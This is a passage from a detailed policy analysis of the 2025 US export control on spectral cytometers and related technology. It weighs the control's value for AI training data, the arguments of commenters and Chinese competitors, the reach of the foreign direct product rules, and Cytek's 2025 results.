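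The measurements were quite accurate. The sample included thousands of copies of the unmutated gene, each with a different DNA tag, and the method wrongly recorded 0.08 percent of them as dark. Among variants with mutations known to destroy the glow, it wrongly recorded 0.24 percent as bright.

At least three quarters of single mutations reduced the glow, most of them only slightly. Combined mutations did more damage than the sum of their individual effects, and half of the proteins with five mutations did not glow at all. Sarkisyan and colleagues detected this kind of interaction between mutations, called epistasis, in up to 30 percent of the variants with several mutations.

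Even this large experiment covered only the immediate surroundings of the natural protein.

| Changes to the protein | Variants measured | Variants possible | Time to sort one cell of each at 10,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,114 | 1,233 | Under a second |
| 2 | 13,010 | 759,528 | 76 seconds |
| 3 | 12,683 | About 312 million | 8.7 hours |
| 4 | 9,759 | About 96 billion | 111 days |
| 5 | 7,215 | About 24 trillion | 76 years |

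The first three columns follow the study's own count of possible variants. The last column is calculated by division and overstates what the method can do, because a reliable estimate needs many cells per variant and someone also has to make all the genes. Measurement alone cannot cover all proteins with five changes, however good the sorter, so a model has to predict the rest.

Sarkisyan and colleagues tried several models on their data. In each of them, the mutations present in a protein add up to a single number,

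p = Σ wᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if mutation i is present and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the weight of that mutation. When they took the logarithm of the brightness to be p itself, the model explained 70 percent of the variation among the variants. When they passed p through an S-shaped curve, so that the protein tolerates some damage and then fails abruptly, the figure rose to 85 percent. A small neural network that learned the shape of the curve reached 93.5 percent. Measurement noise accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation.

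A better model explained much more with the same measurements. These figures describe the fit to variants close to the natural protein, and distant variants are harder to predict. Still, a developer who is short of data can sometimes make progress by other means, such as improving the model.

Later work supports both sides. *Heterogeneity of the GFP fitness landscape and data-driven protein design* (Gonzalez Somermeyer, Fleiss and colleagues, 2022) compared the jellyfish protein with three of its relatives. Two of the four proteins were fragile and two tolerated mutations much better, so measurements of one protein don't reliably predict how mutations will affect even its relatives. This suggests that designers will still need new experiments. The researchers also used their data to design new fluorescent proteins. *Lighting up protein design* (Kudla and Plech, 2022) describes how a neural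 network trained on such data can guide the choice of mutations.

In work that the review *How far can you go?* calls important, Surojit Biswas and colleagues trained a model on a large public collection of natural protein sequences, then gave it measurements of GFP variants. As few as 24 measured variants were enough to guide the search for better ones. The public sequences replaced most of the measurements the search would otherwise have needed, at least for a protein like GFP with many known relatives.

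### How many colors a sort needs

A control that stopped sort-based screens would have some effect, because they produce the data that protein designers most want, but these screens need very few fluorescent colors.

*Scalable and cost-efficient custom gene library assembly from oligopools* used Sarkisyan's method with two colors. It divided the green light of GFP into seven gates and used the red light of a second protein to measure how much protein each cell was making overall, which distinguished cells with brighter variants from cells that were only more productive. *Mistranslation Reduces Mutation Load in Evolving Proteins through Negative Epistasis* evolved GFP toward yellow by repeatedly selecting the brightest cells, using a single channel on a conventional sorter, BD's FACSAria III, at about 10,000 cells a second. A conventional sorter is also enough for human cells. *A nascent peptide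 code for translational control of mRNA stability* sorted 2.5 million of them by the ratio of red to yellow light on an older FACSAria.

A sorter with four detectors, far fewer than the threshold of 26, could do any of these jobs. A laboratory that cannot get a spectral sorter can buy a simpler one and do this work almost as well.

There is reason to expect that measuring more colors will not change much, because a screen can only distinguish as many outcomes as there are tubes to sort into. With two gates for each color, three colors need 2³ = 8 tubes, and 26 colors would need 2²⁶, or about 67 million, which is more than the number of cells in many experiments. Researchers may use more colors to find the right type of cell before they sort it, but a dozen would usually be enough.

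A spectral cytometer's many colors are useful for studying how a mutation or a drug changes the whole state of a cell. A laboratory could treat thousands of samples separately and measure 40 proteins on every cell in each. The cytometer has an advantage over a simple sorter for this work, and it would produce the kind of data that cell models lack. But it does not read DNA, so if a laboratory tests thousands of mutations in one tube, it cannot identify which mutation a cell carries. CITE-seq and similar sequencing methods can read a tag for the mutation together with the cell's RNA and proteins.

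### Existing data and the search by 950 agents

*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, September 2026) is an example of how much developers can still get out of existing data. It describes how agents, copies of Anthropic's Claude model that work through a task on their own, searched DNA datasets. CRISPR, the basis of a widely used gene-editing method, is a bacterial defense system that scientists first noticed as an odd pattern of repeats in DNA.

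Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that about 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours. They gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked out 3,500 candidate systems. They narrowed these to 20 and wrote a report on each. One of the 20, found in viruses that infect bacteria, combines a reverse transcriptase with a partner gene and a long row of evenly spaced repeats.

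Human scientists at Anthropic followed this up in the laboratory and found that infected bacteria copy the repeats into short pieces of RNA. The repeats evidently do something, but nobody yet knows what. There is no evidence that the system edits genes.

Anthropic presented the discovery as largely Claude's own. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding" as his unpublished research, which he had kept in a private Claude account (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). He does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work, and thinks it more likely that people and existing knowledge played a larger part in the search than the word "autonomous" implies. Anthropic has said that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot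 see them, according to a New York Times story republished in The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026).

The dispute matters a lot for judging how independently AI can do science, but less for the question of data. If Mestre is right that he had found the same thing, then two groups made the finding by studying genetic sequences. If he is also right that experts steered the agents, then skilled people matter more, and a control on instruments does not restrict them. Whether or not he is right, neither spectral cytometry nor top-down proteomics seems to have played a part in the agents' search.

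The episode also shows the limits of existing data, since a pattern in DNA did not reveal what the system does. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, whom Recul quotes, says that most of the work lies in getting from an interesting pattern to useful knowledge. Here that will take new measurements, but from ordinary molecular biology experiments rather than 40-color immune profiling.

General-purpose models also speed up biological work by operating the specialized tools. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model made parts of drug design about ten times faster. Without human help, the model chose where on a target a drug should bind, selected protein design software and recovered from failures. The gain came from better use of tools that other people had built and trained.

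Computing power may also make biological AI more capable. According to *RAGenome*, training Evo 2 took several months on thousands of graphics processors. Obtaining the sequences took far fewer resources, because Evo 2's developers compiled them from existing collections. A country that wanted its own version would not need cytometers, because the Arc Institute released both the training set and the model. The country could use the released model, or train its own on the same data with a great deal of computing power.

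Progress in biological AI over the past two years has come mostly from data on sequences, structures and RNA, combined with larger models and more capable agents. It is hard to find a leading model that improved because someone bought an instrument that 3A069 now covers. Purpose-built datasets such as Tahoe-100M show that new measurements also matter, and they may matter more as developers exhaust archived data.

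### The four military uses

Human performance enhancement has the most plausible connection to the controlled instruments. Cytometry can track how a person's immune system responds to infection, exhaustion, injury or a drug, and top-down proteomics can detect changes in muscle proteins. A model trained on such data might predict which soldiers will recover quickly or which treatment will help them. CytoBERT, which was tested on predicting a person's condition from immune cells, is a modest step in this direction.

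However, the main constraint on such a project is the need to recruit volunteers, expose them to known conditions and follow them for months. A military can do this more easily than most universities, which is a reason for concern, but a conventional cytometer would be enough for much of the work. The rule could slow this kind of research somewhat but seems unlikely to determine whether it succeeds.

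Flow cytometry data has little to do with training the AI in brain-machine interfaces. That AI learns from the brain's electrical signals, recorded by electrodes or sensors on the head, and a flow cytometer doesn't measure those signals. It could help engineers improve an implant's materials by showing how the immune system reacts to an implanted electrode, since scar tissue weakens the signal.

Biologically inspired materials depend on protein design, where AI has made great progress. Kudla and Plech mention materials modeled on spider silk among the field's aims. The training data for such designs is mainly sequences and structures. Data labeled with properties like strength and elasticity would help, but laboratories measure these by pulling on a fiber, and a cell sorter cannot measure them. Top-down proteomics might show which chemical modifications a natural material's proteins carry,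 which could be useful to a designer. However, the method works best on small proteins, and many silk proteins weigh more than 200,000 daltons. Data from these instruments therefore has only a weak link to the design of such materials, through some smaller proteins.

BIS qualified its reference to biological weapons with "possibly," and the published evidence does not support a stronger claim. The Evo 2 results suggest that a model's usefulness in this area depends heavily on whether it was trained on the relevant biological data, so the general concern about data is reasonable. But the data in that case was genetic sequence, though data from experiments that measure the effects of mutations can also matter. Detailed immune measurements are valuable for developing vaccines and treatments, and no public evidence shows that a model trained on them has brought anyone closer to a weapon. Most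 of the data of concern comes from sequencers and simple cell sorters, which 3A069 does not cover.

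## The comments of March 2025 and the foreign suppliers

Even if data from the controlled instruments mattered more than it does today, the rule could keep it from Chinese developers only if Chinese laboratories had trouble getting similar instruments elsewhere. BIS made no finding on whether they would, and it did not discuss foreign makers in the rule.

The subject came up during the two-month public comment period that ended on 17 March 2025. BIS let companies file confidential evidence alongside a public version of their comments, so any sales figures manufacturers gave BIS may never become public.

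### The US-China Business Council's objections

The US-China Business Council, which has more than 270 member companies, argued that export controls work only when buyers cannot get a comparable item from outside the United States. Otherwise, in its view, American companies lose the sale and the buyer gets the instrument anyway. It also complained that BIS had not consulted industry and had issued the rule four days before a change of administration.

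For cytometers, the council cited one Chinese firm that had published a spectral product with 64 channels and a second that had published one with 38. For mass spectrometers, it pointed to foreign competitors that manufacture in Singapore, the UK and the EU. It did not name any of these companies. It also did not cite a Chinese mass spectrometer, though it had good reason to if a good one existed. The omission is weak evidence that Chinese makers were further behind in mass spectrometry than in cytometry.

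The council also cited a survey of its members, in which 43 percent of the companies reported being affected by US export controls. Of those, 48 percent had lost sales to Chinese competitors and 30 percent to other foreign competitors, or about 21 and 13 percent of all the companies surveyed. Some companies may be in both groups. But the figures cover all US export controls, including those on chips, and come from an organization that wants looser controls. The comment doesn't give the number of companies that answered, the size of the losses or any figure for laboratory instruments.

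The council warned that the rule would speed up China's efforts to replace imports. It noted that China's five-year plan for 2021 to 2025 called for stronger domestic manufacturing of high-end scientific instruments, and that the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, held a study session on the subject in 2023. Both came before the rule, and the two Chinese cytometers must also have been in development well before January 2025, since designing a spectral cytometer takes more than two months. So the rule did not create these competitors, although it may have brought them customers. The timing also weakens the case for the rule, because Chinese makers were already catching up when BIS acted.

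### What the council wanted changed

The council asked BIS to suspend the rule indefinitely and rewrite it. If BIS would not do that, the council wanted a pause of at least 60 days, or a temporary general license that would let sales continue during a review.

The council wanted the rewritten entry to cover only items that no foreign company can supply. Taken literally, this would remove most of the cytometer control. If BIS set the threshold just above 64 channels and dropped the separate test for spectral design, Agilent's NovoCyte Opteon would be the only American model in the earlier comparison still controlled. But detector counts are a crude measure of quality, and a Chinese instrument with 64 channels isn't necessarily as good as an American one with 64. A fairer test would compare the instruments' performance, which the council did not attempt.

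The council also proposed a new license exception, called MED, for hospitals and "entities involved in drug development, medical research, and medicine". The complaint behind this is reasonable, because BIS's medical exclusion does not take into account China's approval of Cytek's Northern Lights for diagnosis, which Laser Focus World's *Spectral flow cytometry system is cleared for clinical use in China* (2019) reported. Still, the proposed exception would cover almost everyone who buys a cytometer. Military medical universities would qualify because they do medical research, and BIS's concern is that the same measurements can serve both a hospital and an army. An exception limited to civilian hospitals and to instruments registered for diagnosis in the destination country would address the complaint while weakening the rule much less.

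If BIS kept a license requirement, the council wanted it to review applications for these entries case by case or with a presumption of approval. Case-by-case review seems the most defensible of its requests, because it would let officials treat a children's leukemia ward differently from a defense laboratory while keeping the power to refuse. But it would be slower and less predictable than a near-automatic refusal, and officials would have to judge what a buyer might later do with its data.

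The last request was for BIS to confirm that 3E069 does not cover after-sales service and upgrades. Ordinary repair should already be outside the entry, but the EAR's definition of production includes assembly and testing, and a service engineer may need the same alignment procedure that the factory uses. Upgrades are harder to exclude, because a company that helps a customer add lasers and detectors to a 20-detector machine until it has 30 detectors is arguably helping to produce a controlled instrument.

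The council's fallback proposal was to make License Exception TSR available for China. BIS would have to change the terms of the exception as well as the list of eligible countries. Under the current terms, BIS requires the importer to promise not to release the technology to nationals of Group D:1 countries, which include China, so a Chinese service company would have to promise not to show the technology to its own Chinese staff.

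### A supporter's case for the rule

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute focused on national security, welcomed the rule within a week. FDD's *New U.S. Export Controls Seek to Prevent China From Weaponizing Biotech* (2025), a policy brief rather than a comment to BIS, argues that the Chinese military is "deeply embedded" in the country's biotechnology sector. It cites the military's ties to BGI and MGI Tech and a leading Chinese military textbook that treats biology as a domain of "military struggle" and discusses using biological tools to improve soldiers' performance.

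This answers part of the council's argument. If a civilian laboratory may share its results with the military, mostly civilian use is less reassuring, and officials can't rely much on a buyer's stated purpose. The textbook also fits BIS's emphasis on human performance enhancement. But BGI and MGI are best known for DNA sequencing, so their military ties do little to explain a control on cytometers.

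FDD does not discuss whether China could buy comparable instruments elsewhere, but it calls for more coordination with allies, including an "International Biotechnology Security Forum". FDD and the council disagree less than one might expect, because both think it matters what other suppliers do. The council concludes that the United States should control less as long as others sell freely, while FDD wants the United States to persuade the others to adopt controls too.

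### How good are the Chinese cytometers?

The CytoStellar, from Beijing Challen Biotechnology (Challenbio), is a likely candidate for the council's 38-channel instrument. Challenbio's sales brochure, *Full-Spectrum Flow Cytometry Analyzer*, describes a version with three lasers, 38 fluorescence channels, and three channels for scattered light. The Northern Lights also has 38 fluorescence channels. The CytoStellar uses least-squares unmixing, as most spectral cytometers do, and the brochure includes a panel that measures 31 colors at once. Challenbio also advertises that the instrument can detect particles smaller than 80 nanometers, close to the 70 nanometers that Cytek gives for its optional small-particle detector.

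The CytoStellar would be controlled under both tests if BIS's entry applied to it. Challenbio also advertises versions with up to five lasers and 78 fluorescence channels, more than the 64 that the council attributed to the other Chinese firm. A Belarusian medical website carries the English brochure, so the company may also be looking for customers in Belarus, where American makers' export license applications face a presumption of denial.

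These figures come from a seller, and some look optimistic. The seller claims up to 70 colors for the larger versions, but the largest panel in the review by Astakhova and colleagues had 50. A channel count also doesn't show how noisy the detectors are, whether the lasers stay aligned for months, or whether two machines of the same model give the same results. Those properties matter a great deal for a large training set, because small differences between machines can look like differences between patients.

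Challenbio (2024) counted eight articles in international journals by April 2024 that used two of Challen's earlier instruments, the three-laser cytometers it launched in 2022. Cytek's own count for its spectral products averages several hundred a year. The comparison is unfair to Challen, because its instruments were newer and did not include the CytoStellar, but the gap is still very large. Independent users had much less experience with Challen's machines than with Cytek's, whatever their quality.

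*Technology Restrictions and Tariff Wars* (2025), from the Beijing distributor SIMPLAB, gives a similar hint from within the Chinese market. It presents the US controls as an opportunity for domestic brands and promotes Mindray's BriCyte MX, which has three lasers and 14 colors, as a substitute. That may be enough for routine work, but it doesn't replace a 40-color instrument, and an American cytometer with the same number of lasers and colors would not need a license under 3A069. SIMPLAB is Mindray's authorized distributor, so its praise for the machine is weak evidence. Its admission that export bans "reveal gaps" in China's medical research capabilities is more informative, because SIMPLAB has no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

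Chinese laboratories can apparently buy a domestic spectral cytometer, though in early 2025 it was probably somewhat worse than an American one, or at least a riskier purchase. Running the same blood samples on both would be the best way to measure the difference, as Heubeck and colleagues did with the FACSymphony A5 and the Aurora. If the CytoStellar matched an American instrument as closely as those two matched each other, that would undermine much of the case for the cytometer control.

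### When US law reaches a foreign instrument

The council wrote that mass spectrometers made in Singapore, the UK and the EU are not subject to the new license requirements. This is probably true of many of them, but a foreign-made instrument can fall under US law because it contains American parts or was made with American technology.

The rule on parts, called the de minimis rule, limits the US share of an instrument's value to 25 percent for China and 10 percent for Group E countries, according to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. Under BIS's *Guidelines for De Minimis Rules*, a US part counts toward that share only if it would itself need a license for the destination, and parts that could be shipped under License Exception GBS don't count. Entry 3A069 does not list parts, so an American laser or detector counts only if another entry or restriction requires a license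 for it.

Suppose a Japanese company sells a spectral cytometer for $400,000, and $120,000 of that is American parts. Only the parts that would need a license for China count toward the US share. If those parts are worth $48,000, the share is 12 percent rather than 30. That is below the 25 percent limit for China, so the company can ship the cytometer to Shanghai without a BIS license. The same 12 percent would exceed the lower limit for Iran, and more of the parts would probably need a license for Iran. Few foreign cytometers seem likely to reach 25 percent by this method.

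The method also produces an odd result when the US content is a whole instrument. If a foreign company builds a $300,000 US spectral cytometer into a $1.5 million automated screening line, the US share is 20 percent. The line could apparently go to China without a US license if the cytometer is essential to it and normally sold as part of it, even though the cytometer would need a license on its own.

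American technology doesn't count in this calculation, however much of the design it accounts for. It falls under separate rules, the foreign direct product rules. A direct product is, roughly, something made directly by using a technology. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* contains several versions, and the one for national security items appears to cover instruments that a foreign factory builds directly from 3E069 technology and sends to Group D:1 or Group E. It applies because the technology requires a written assurance, such as the promise an importer makes under TSR, and because BIS controls the instruments for national security. Until January 2025, the instruments were in 3A999 and BIS did not control them for that reason. By starting to do so, BIS seems to have extended US law to some foreign-made instruments, without mentioning this in the rule. BIS's summary, *Section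 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), sets out the same conditions but dates from a month before 3E069 existed.

| Instrument | Destination | Subject to US controls? |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral cytometer designed and built in Japan with Japanese technology, 12 percent controlled US parts | China | Probably not |
| Spectral cytometer built in Singapore from a US company's unpublished production drawings | China | It seems so, with a presumption of denial |
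| The same Singapore-built cytometer, with few US parts | Brazil | No |
| Spectral cytometer designed and built in Beijing with Chinese technology and few controlled US parts | A university in Shanghai | No |

The second case means that American companies cannot avoid the rule simply by moving production abroad. It could also affect a foreign company that did some of its design work in a US subsidiary. It is less clear whether the rule covers a factory in Germany. Germany is in Country Group A:1, so sending the drawings there requires neither TSR nor the signed promise. The wording seems to make coverage depend on the kind of technology, not on whether anyone signed, but a company could argue otherwise.

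The rule also covers instruments made in a plant if the plant itself, or a piece of equipment essential to production, is the direct product of US technology that requires a written assurance. Testing equipment can count as essential, and the technology behind it does not have to be classified under 3E069. In principle, a Japanese cytometer could become subject to US controls because the factory tests its optics on a machine built from controlled US designs. It is hard to see how BIS would discover this, or how a small instrument maker would know.

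A much broader version of the rule applies to Russia and Belarus. It covers any item on the US control list that is made with almost any kind of technology on that list. According to BIS, the list includes ordinary cytometers, in 3A999. BIS has also written a broad version for advanced computing chips, and that version can apply to sales to companies headquartered in China even when they take delivery elsewhere. BIS did not write a broad version for laboratory instruments, so a Japanese or European company that designs and builds them with its own technology can sell to China unless its own government objects.

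### Would allies adopt the same control?

Japan, the UK and the EU states seem to have had no matching control in early 2025. BIS cited none in the rule, FDD was still urging coordination, and the council assumed foreign competitors were free to sell.

This differs from how BIS had handled some other technologies months earlier. Its 2024 rule on quantum and other advanced technologies followed controls that partner countries had already introduced. COGR, an association of US research universities, supported aligning US rules with those of partner countries and stressed the value of research collaboration. BIS has also added some controls first and sought agreement afterwards. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe a rule that put certain very fast cameras under a temporary entry while BIS sought multilateral support.

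BIS also considered foreign availability in the camera rule. It removed a license requirement for some other cameras going to military users in Group A:1 countries, partly because companies outside the United States, including in China, now made them widely. But this change was for sales to allies. BIS did not conclude that Chinese production was a reason to sell freely to China, as the council wanted it to do for cytometers. The precedent gives the council little support, because 3A069 instruments already go to A:1 countries without a license.

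An international agreement on these instruments would be hard to reach. The Wassenaar Arrangement works by consensus, so Russia, as a member, could block one there. The Australia Group includes neither Russia nor China, but it deals with chemical and biological weapons, while most of BIS's stated concerns were about other military uses. An ally would also have to accept that its companies should give up Chinese sales because of what an AI system might one day learn from the data. BIS offered little public evidence for that concern, and a Japanese or German official might reasonably ask for more.

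The United States could instead pressure foreign governments to adopt their own controls. For one kind of chipmaking equipment, BIS has removed the de minimis limit for certain uses, unless the country the equipment comes from has its own control on it. Foreign makers covered by this rule are under US law until their governments adopt such a control. BIS could do the same for cytometers, but it would be using diplomatic effort on a much less important technology, and the rule would not affect instruments with no controlled American parts.

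### Delay as a reason to keep the control

A control can be useful even if China can still get these instruments, as long as it makes buyers wait, pay more or settle for something worse. If a laboratory has spent years developing 40-color panels on an Aurora, moving them to another machine means measuring the reference spectra again, checking that the dyes still separate and retraining staff. That could plausibly take months, and a smaller maker may not be able to deliver or repair instruments as quickly.

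The loss in data may be modest once the new instrument is running. If a laboratory has to measure 31 markers instead of 40, it records about 22 percent fewer values per cell. At the same speed, it could collect the same total number of values by running the machine 29 percent longer, though it would still have no data on the other nine markers.

A delay probably hurts ordinary research more than the determined military program that BIS worries about most, which is a serious problem for this defense of the rule. A government program to measure the same proteins in tens of thousands of soldiers would need many identical machines, a fixed panel and strict procedures, but not necessarily the best cytometer in the world. It could choose a domestic 38-channel model, pay the maker to improve it and design the panel around it from the start. A university immunologist with one grant and an existing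 panel has fewer options.

Evidence about delay would have to come from what laboratories bought and when. Chinese institutions already own the controlled instruments. Shenzhen Medical Academy of Research and Translation's *Full Spectrum High-Definition Cell Sorter Cytek Aurora CS* lists a sorter with 64 fluorescence detectors. The China Academy of Chinese Medical Sciences' *高速量化成像流式细胞仪Spectral Cell Sorter with High-Speed Cell Imaging* describes a BD FACSDiscover S8 with 56 fluorescence detectors that staff were still installing. If the S8 arrived after 16 January 2025, that would suggest an approved license or some other way around the rule. But the page gives the purchase date as 1 January 1970, which many computer systems show when nobody has entered a date.

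Order and delivery dates from a few dozen such facilities would be much more useful, along with the instrument each laboratory first requested and the one it eventually got. Tender documents might supply some of this. The delay would hardly matter if most laboratories that lost an American order were running a Japanese or Chinese instrument within three months. If many still had no instrument after a year, or had settled for a 14-color one, the rule would have had a real effect on what they could measure.

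Tariffs make sales figures harder to interpret. SIMPLAB reports that China imposed an 84 percent tariff on American goods from 10 April 2025, less than three months after the rule, so American sales could have collapsed even without the rule. One way to separate the two effects is to compare controlled American cytometers with uncontrolled ones, which faced the same tariff. If orders for spectral models fell by 70 percent and orders for conventional models with fewer than 26 detectors fell by 30 percent, the difference of 40 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the license requirement's effect. The estimate would be less reliable for a company like Cytek, which also has a factory in China.

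Even a large drop in American sales would not show that Chinese laboratories produced less data, since they might have bought the same number of instruments from non-American suppliers. Testing this would require counting the large-panel datasets that the laboratories published before and after the rule and noting which machines produced them, though the count would not include military datasets.

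## The rule in force, 2025 to December 2026

The rule appears to still be in force in December 2026, with its January 2025 wording. In the eCFR of 12 August 2026, entry 3A069 has the same two paragraphs, the same threshold of 26 detectors and the same medical exclusion. BIS does not seem to have suspended the rule, made it final or published a response to the March 2025 comments. Exporters still have to comply, because an interim final rule binds them until BIS changes it, and this one sets no deadline for a change.

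### The regulatory freeze and the two years after it

The rule had been in effect for four days when President Trump took office. One of his first actions let agencies postpone until 21 March 2025 any rules that had not yet taken effect. The law firm WilmerHale judged in *Hic Sunt Dracones* (2025) that the freeze was unlikely to reach the laboratory equipment rule, because it had taken effect at once. A BIS rule on Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars, which had gone through two rounds of public notice, looked more exposed because it was not due to take effect until 17 March. Skipping the proposal stage therefore probably also protected the laboratory equipment rule from the freeze.

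WilmerHale added that the comment periods gave the new officials a chance to reconsider all of these rules. They abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, which was issued the same week. The laboratory equipment rule seems to have drawn no similar attention.

| Date | Event | Effect on the laboratory equipment controls |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | The rule takes effect | License requirements begin |
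| 20 January 2025 | The new administration lets agencies freeze pending rules | Apparently none |
| 18 February 2025 | The allowance for goods already in transit ends | Late shipments need a license too |
| 17 March 2025 | The comment period closes | None |
| 13 May 2025 | BIS announces that it is rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule | None |
| 2 September 2025 | BIS eases exports to Syria | Possibly better chances for some Syrian buyers |
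| 3 February 2026 | BIS takes Cambodia out of Country Group D:5 | Case-by-case review for Cambodia |
| 19 November 2026 | BIS formally removes the AI Diffusion Rule | None to the license requirement |

Syria is in Country Group E, so the January 2025 rule sets a presumption of denial for exports there. But according to Miller & Chevalier, since September 2025 BIS has favored applications that support Syria's economic development or its people, and has reviewed those with dual-use purposes case by case. It is unclear how this fits with the stricter policy for 3A069. An application to export a cytometer to a hospital in Damascus might now have a reasonable chance of approval.

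The rule went two years without amendments, but this does not show that officials decided to keep it. Miller & Chevalier describes BIS as relatively inactive for most of the administration's first year and a half, with high staff turnover and a long government shutdown. The firm's August 2026 review covers the biotechnology rule in two sentences and reports no later change. The rule affects a handful of instrument makers, so officials could easily leave it alone whatever they thought of it.

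The Bureau of Industry and Security's November 2026 rule on chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, which had occupied the paragraph numbers meant for the laboratory equipment policy. This should free those numbers, but BIS would probably still have to publish a correction to add the missing paragraphs to the code. The summary of the November rule does not mention laboratory equipment.

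### When BIS loosens a control: firearms and drones

BIS did loosen some other controls in this period, which gives an idea of what it might take to loosen this one.

In September 2025 BIS rescinded most of an earlier interim final rule on civilian firearms. According to Miller & Chevalier, this removed a presumption of denial for 36 countries that BIS had called high-risk, license requirements for sporting shotguns and gun sights going to allies, and short license terms with extra paperwork. BIS wrote in the Federal Register that some of these restrictions had "imposed unnecessary regulatory burdens" on exporters and foreign users, and that the change would let it use its resources better.

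BIS kept four new control list entries from the earlier rule and a requirement that exporters classify their goods more precisely in export filings. It could treat cytometers the same way, by keeping 3A069 and the filings but replacing the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The government would then know more than it did before 2025 about where the instruments go, and a hospital in Shanghai would have some chance of buying one.

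Drones are a closer parallel because foreign availability was part of the argument. In June 2025 the president issued an order, "Unleashing American Drone Dominance", directing BIS to help the industry export. BIS responded in January 2026 by easing controls on some civil drones that can fly for less than an hour. *BIS Updates Export Controls for Certain UAVs* (2026), by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, describes the aim as matching the controls to the commercial market.

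Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Further Eases Export Controls for Drones* (2026) reports that BIS eased controls further in August by raising the national security threshold for certain drones from 30 minutes of flight to three hours and dropping the ability to fly in gusty wind as a criterion. BIS reasoned that commercial drones were so widely available worldwide that many of the old criteria no longer separated sensitive drones from ordinary ones, and that license requirements might push foreign partners toward other suppliers.

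This is much the same argument the US-China Business Council had made about cytometers, so BIS evidently accepts it in some cases. But a presidential order supported the drone industry, and instrument makers do not seem to have had anything similar. Foreign supply was also better established for drones than for spectral cytometers, whose Chinese makers had only a short track record. And the cytometer rule is aimed mainly at China, while the lost drone sales that concerned BIS were to foreign partners.

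The August rule also shows how BIS might loosen 3A069 without giving it up. When BIS relaxed controls on some drones, it kept a license requirement for military users and military uses. It could do the same for cytometers by raising the threshold from 26 detectors to, say, 40, changing the separate test for spectral design to match, and requiring a license below the new threshold only for the Chinese military.

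Such a restriction would probably work less well for cytometers than for drones. An army can't use a civilian drone until someone hands it over, and investigators can look for that physical handover, whereas a civilian laboratory can keep its cytometer and send the army a copy of the data. If BIS is worried about the data, it has a reason to be stricter about civilian buyers of cytometers than of drones. On the other hand, BIS moved some advanced chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, and chips are linked much more directly to AI.

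### Cytek Biosciences as a test case

Cytek is the most useful company to look at because its spectral cytometers, all of which meet the description in 3A069, bring in a large share of its revenue. It makes instruments in Fremont, California; Wuxi, China; and Singapore.

In its annual report for 2025, Cytek Biosciences warns that the license requirements may significantly harm its sales, manufacturing and research. It calls the impact "difficult to quantify" and says the requirements make its results harder to forecast. Companies write such warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not evidence of a large loss. The mention of manufacturing and research is more informative because it suggests that the control on technology matters to Cytek as well as the control on finished machines.

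A customer in Shanghai can order a cytometer built at Cytek's Wuxi plant, so that it never crosses a border, but the foreign direct product rules may still require a license for it. Cytek presumably sent much of its production technology to Wuxi before January 2025, when doing so required no license, and it is unclear whether those rules cover instruments built from the older drawings. Sending new unpublished drawings that fall under 3E069 does require a license, and applications face a presumption of denial. The Wuxi plant may therefore keep building 2024 models while Cytek makes newer ones in Fremont.

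The Singapore plant may have more to do with tariffs. An instrument made there avoids China's tariffs on American goods and America's tariffs on Chinese goods, but going by the direct product rules, it would still need a license for China. In August 2025, Cytek added its Singapore subsidiary to a laser supply agreement that already covered Fremont and Wuxi, which fits either explanation.

Cytek's results show no collapse. The table's split by customer type comes from applying the company's rounded percentages to its revenue, so each figure in it could be off by about $1 million.

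| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $200.5 million | $201.5 million | +$1.0 million |
| Instruments placed | 667 | 630 | −37 |
| Revenue from academic and government institutions | About $80 million | About $85 million | About +$4 million |
| Revenue from companies and distributors | About $120 million | About $117 million | About −$3 million |
| Net loss | $6.0 million | $66.5 million | +$60.5 million |

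Cytek's revenue grew by 0.5 percent in 2025, compared with 3.9 percent the year before. The company had forecast revenue of $204 million to $212 million, and the result was $2.5 million below the bottom of that range and $6.5 million below the middle. But companies usually issue such forecasts with their annual results in February. If Cytek did, it already knew about the license requirement and had probably allowed for it, so the shortfall would reflect only what it had not foreseen.

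The number of instruments fell by 37, or 5.5 percent. The rule could have reduced sales in China by more than that, because growth elsewhere may have offset part of the drop. Cytek launched a new spectral model, the Aurora Evo, in May 2025, which may have helped sales in other markets. The much larger net loss is weak evidence of the rule's effect, because the loss grew by $60 million while revenue rose by $1 million. The increase must come mostly from costs, taxes or accounting charges, and tariffs on components could account for some of it.

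Cuts in American research funding are another possible cause of the weak year. Cytek warns about reductions at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, and about canceled and delayed grants. But its revenue from academic and government institutions seems to have risen in 2025, while revenue from companies and distributors fell. This is limited evidence against funding cuts as the main cause, because the revenue figures are worldwide and a rise at European universities could hide a fall at American ones.

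The effect of tariffs on sales is harder to separate from the effect of the rule. Cytek writes that foreign customers may respond to tariffs by delaying orders or buying from competitors, and a Chinese laboratory that expects a license refusal would do the same. Comparing sales of controlled and uncontrolled models would help only partly, because Cytek's uncontrolled Guava cytometers go mostly to entry-level and mid-range users, who may react differently to a higher price. Timing does not help much either, because the tariffs followed the rule within three months and a sale can take six months or longer.

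Company-wide figures therefore cannot show the separate effects in China of license refusals, tariffs and general wariness of American suppliers. Separating them would require Cytek's sales in China, broken down by product and by the plant that built each instrument. Even then, wariness would be hard to distinguish from the other two, because a buyer who chooses a Japanese machine rarely has to explain why.

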